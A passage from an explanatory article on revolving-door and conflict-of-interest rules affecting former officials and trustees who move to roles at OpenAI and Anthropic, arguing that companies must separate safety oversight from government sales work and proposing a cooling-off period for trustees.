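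These rules still permit a good deal. Driscoll can advise OpenAI on strategy from his first day. He resigned in 2026 after months of tension with Hegseth, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026). The company says he will concentrate on work with American allies, which may partly reflect the limits on lobbying at home. Hruby headed the NNSA when it began testing Claude in 2024 and joined Anthropic's council seven months after leaving office. The one-year rule would have kept her from lobbying the agency for Anthropic until January 2026. It had expired by the time the agency sent its stop-work orders, but there is no public sign that she intervened.

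A different law bars officials still in government from working on matters that affect the finances of an organisation they help to direct. Christiano's promise to avoid OpenAI's business at CAISI follows from this law. Staying out of evaluations of all other companies' models is also sensible, since a bad result for Anthropic could be worth a great deal to OpenAI.

The law protects the government's decisions from the company's influence but does almost nothing to protect a company's safety decisions from its own sales effort, so companies have to keep the two separate themselves. Anthropic has done this poorly in two cases. Fontaine helped choose the company's directors while sitting on a council meant largely to expand its government work. In August 2026 another trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the Trust to manage Anthropic's relations with governments, reporting to its president,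 according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Cuéllar has wide experience of government and may do the job very well, but trustees who can hope for a senior post have a reason not to annoy the executives they oversee, even if they own no shares. A waiting period of a year or two, like the one for officials who leave the Pentagon, would remove much of that incentive.
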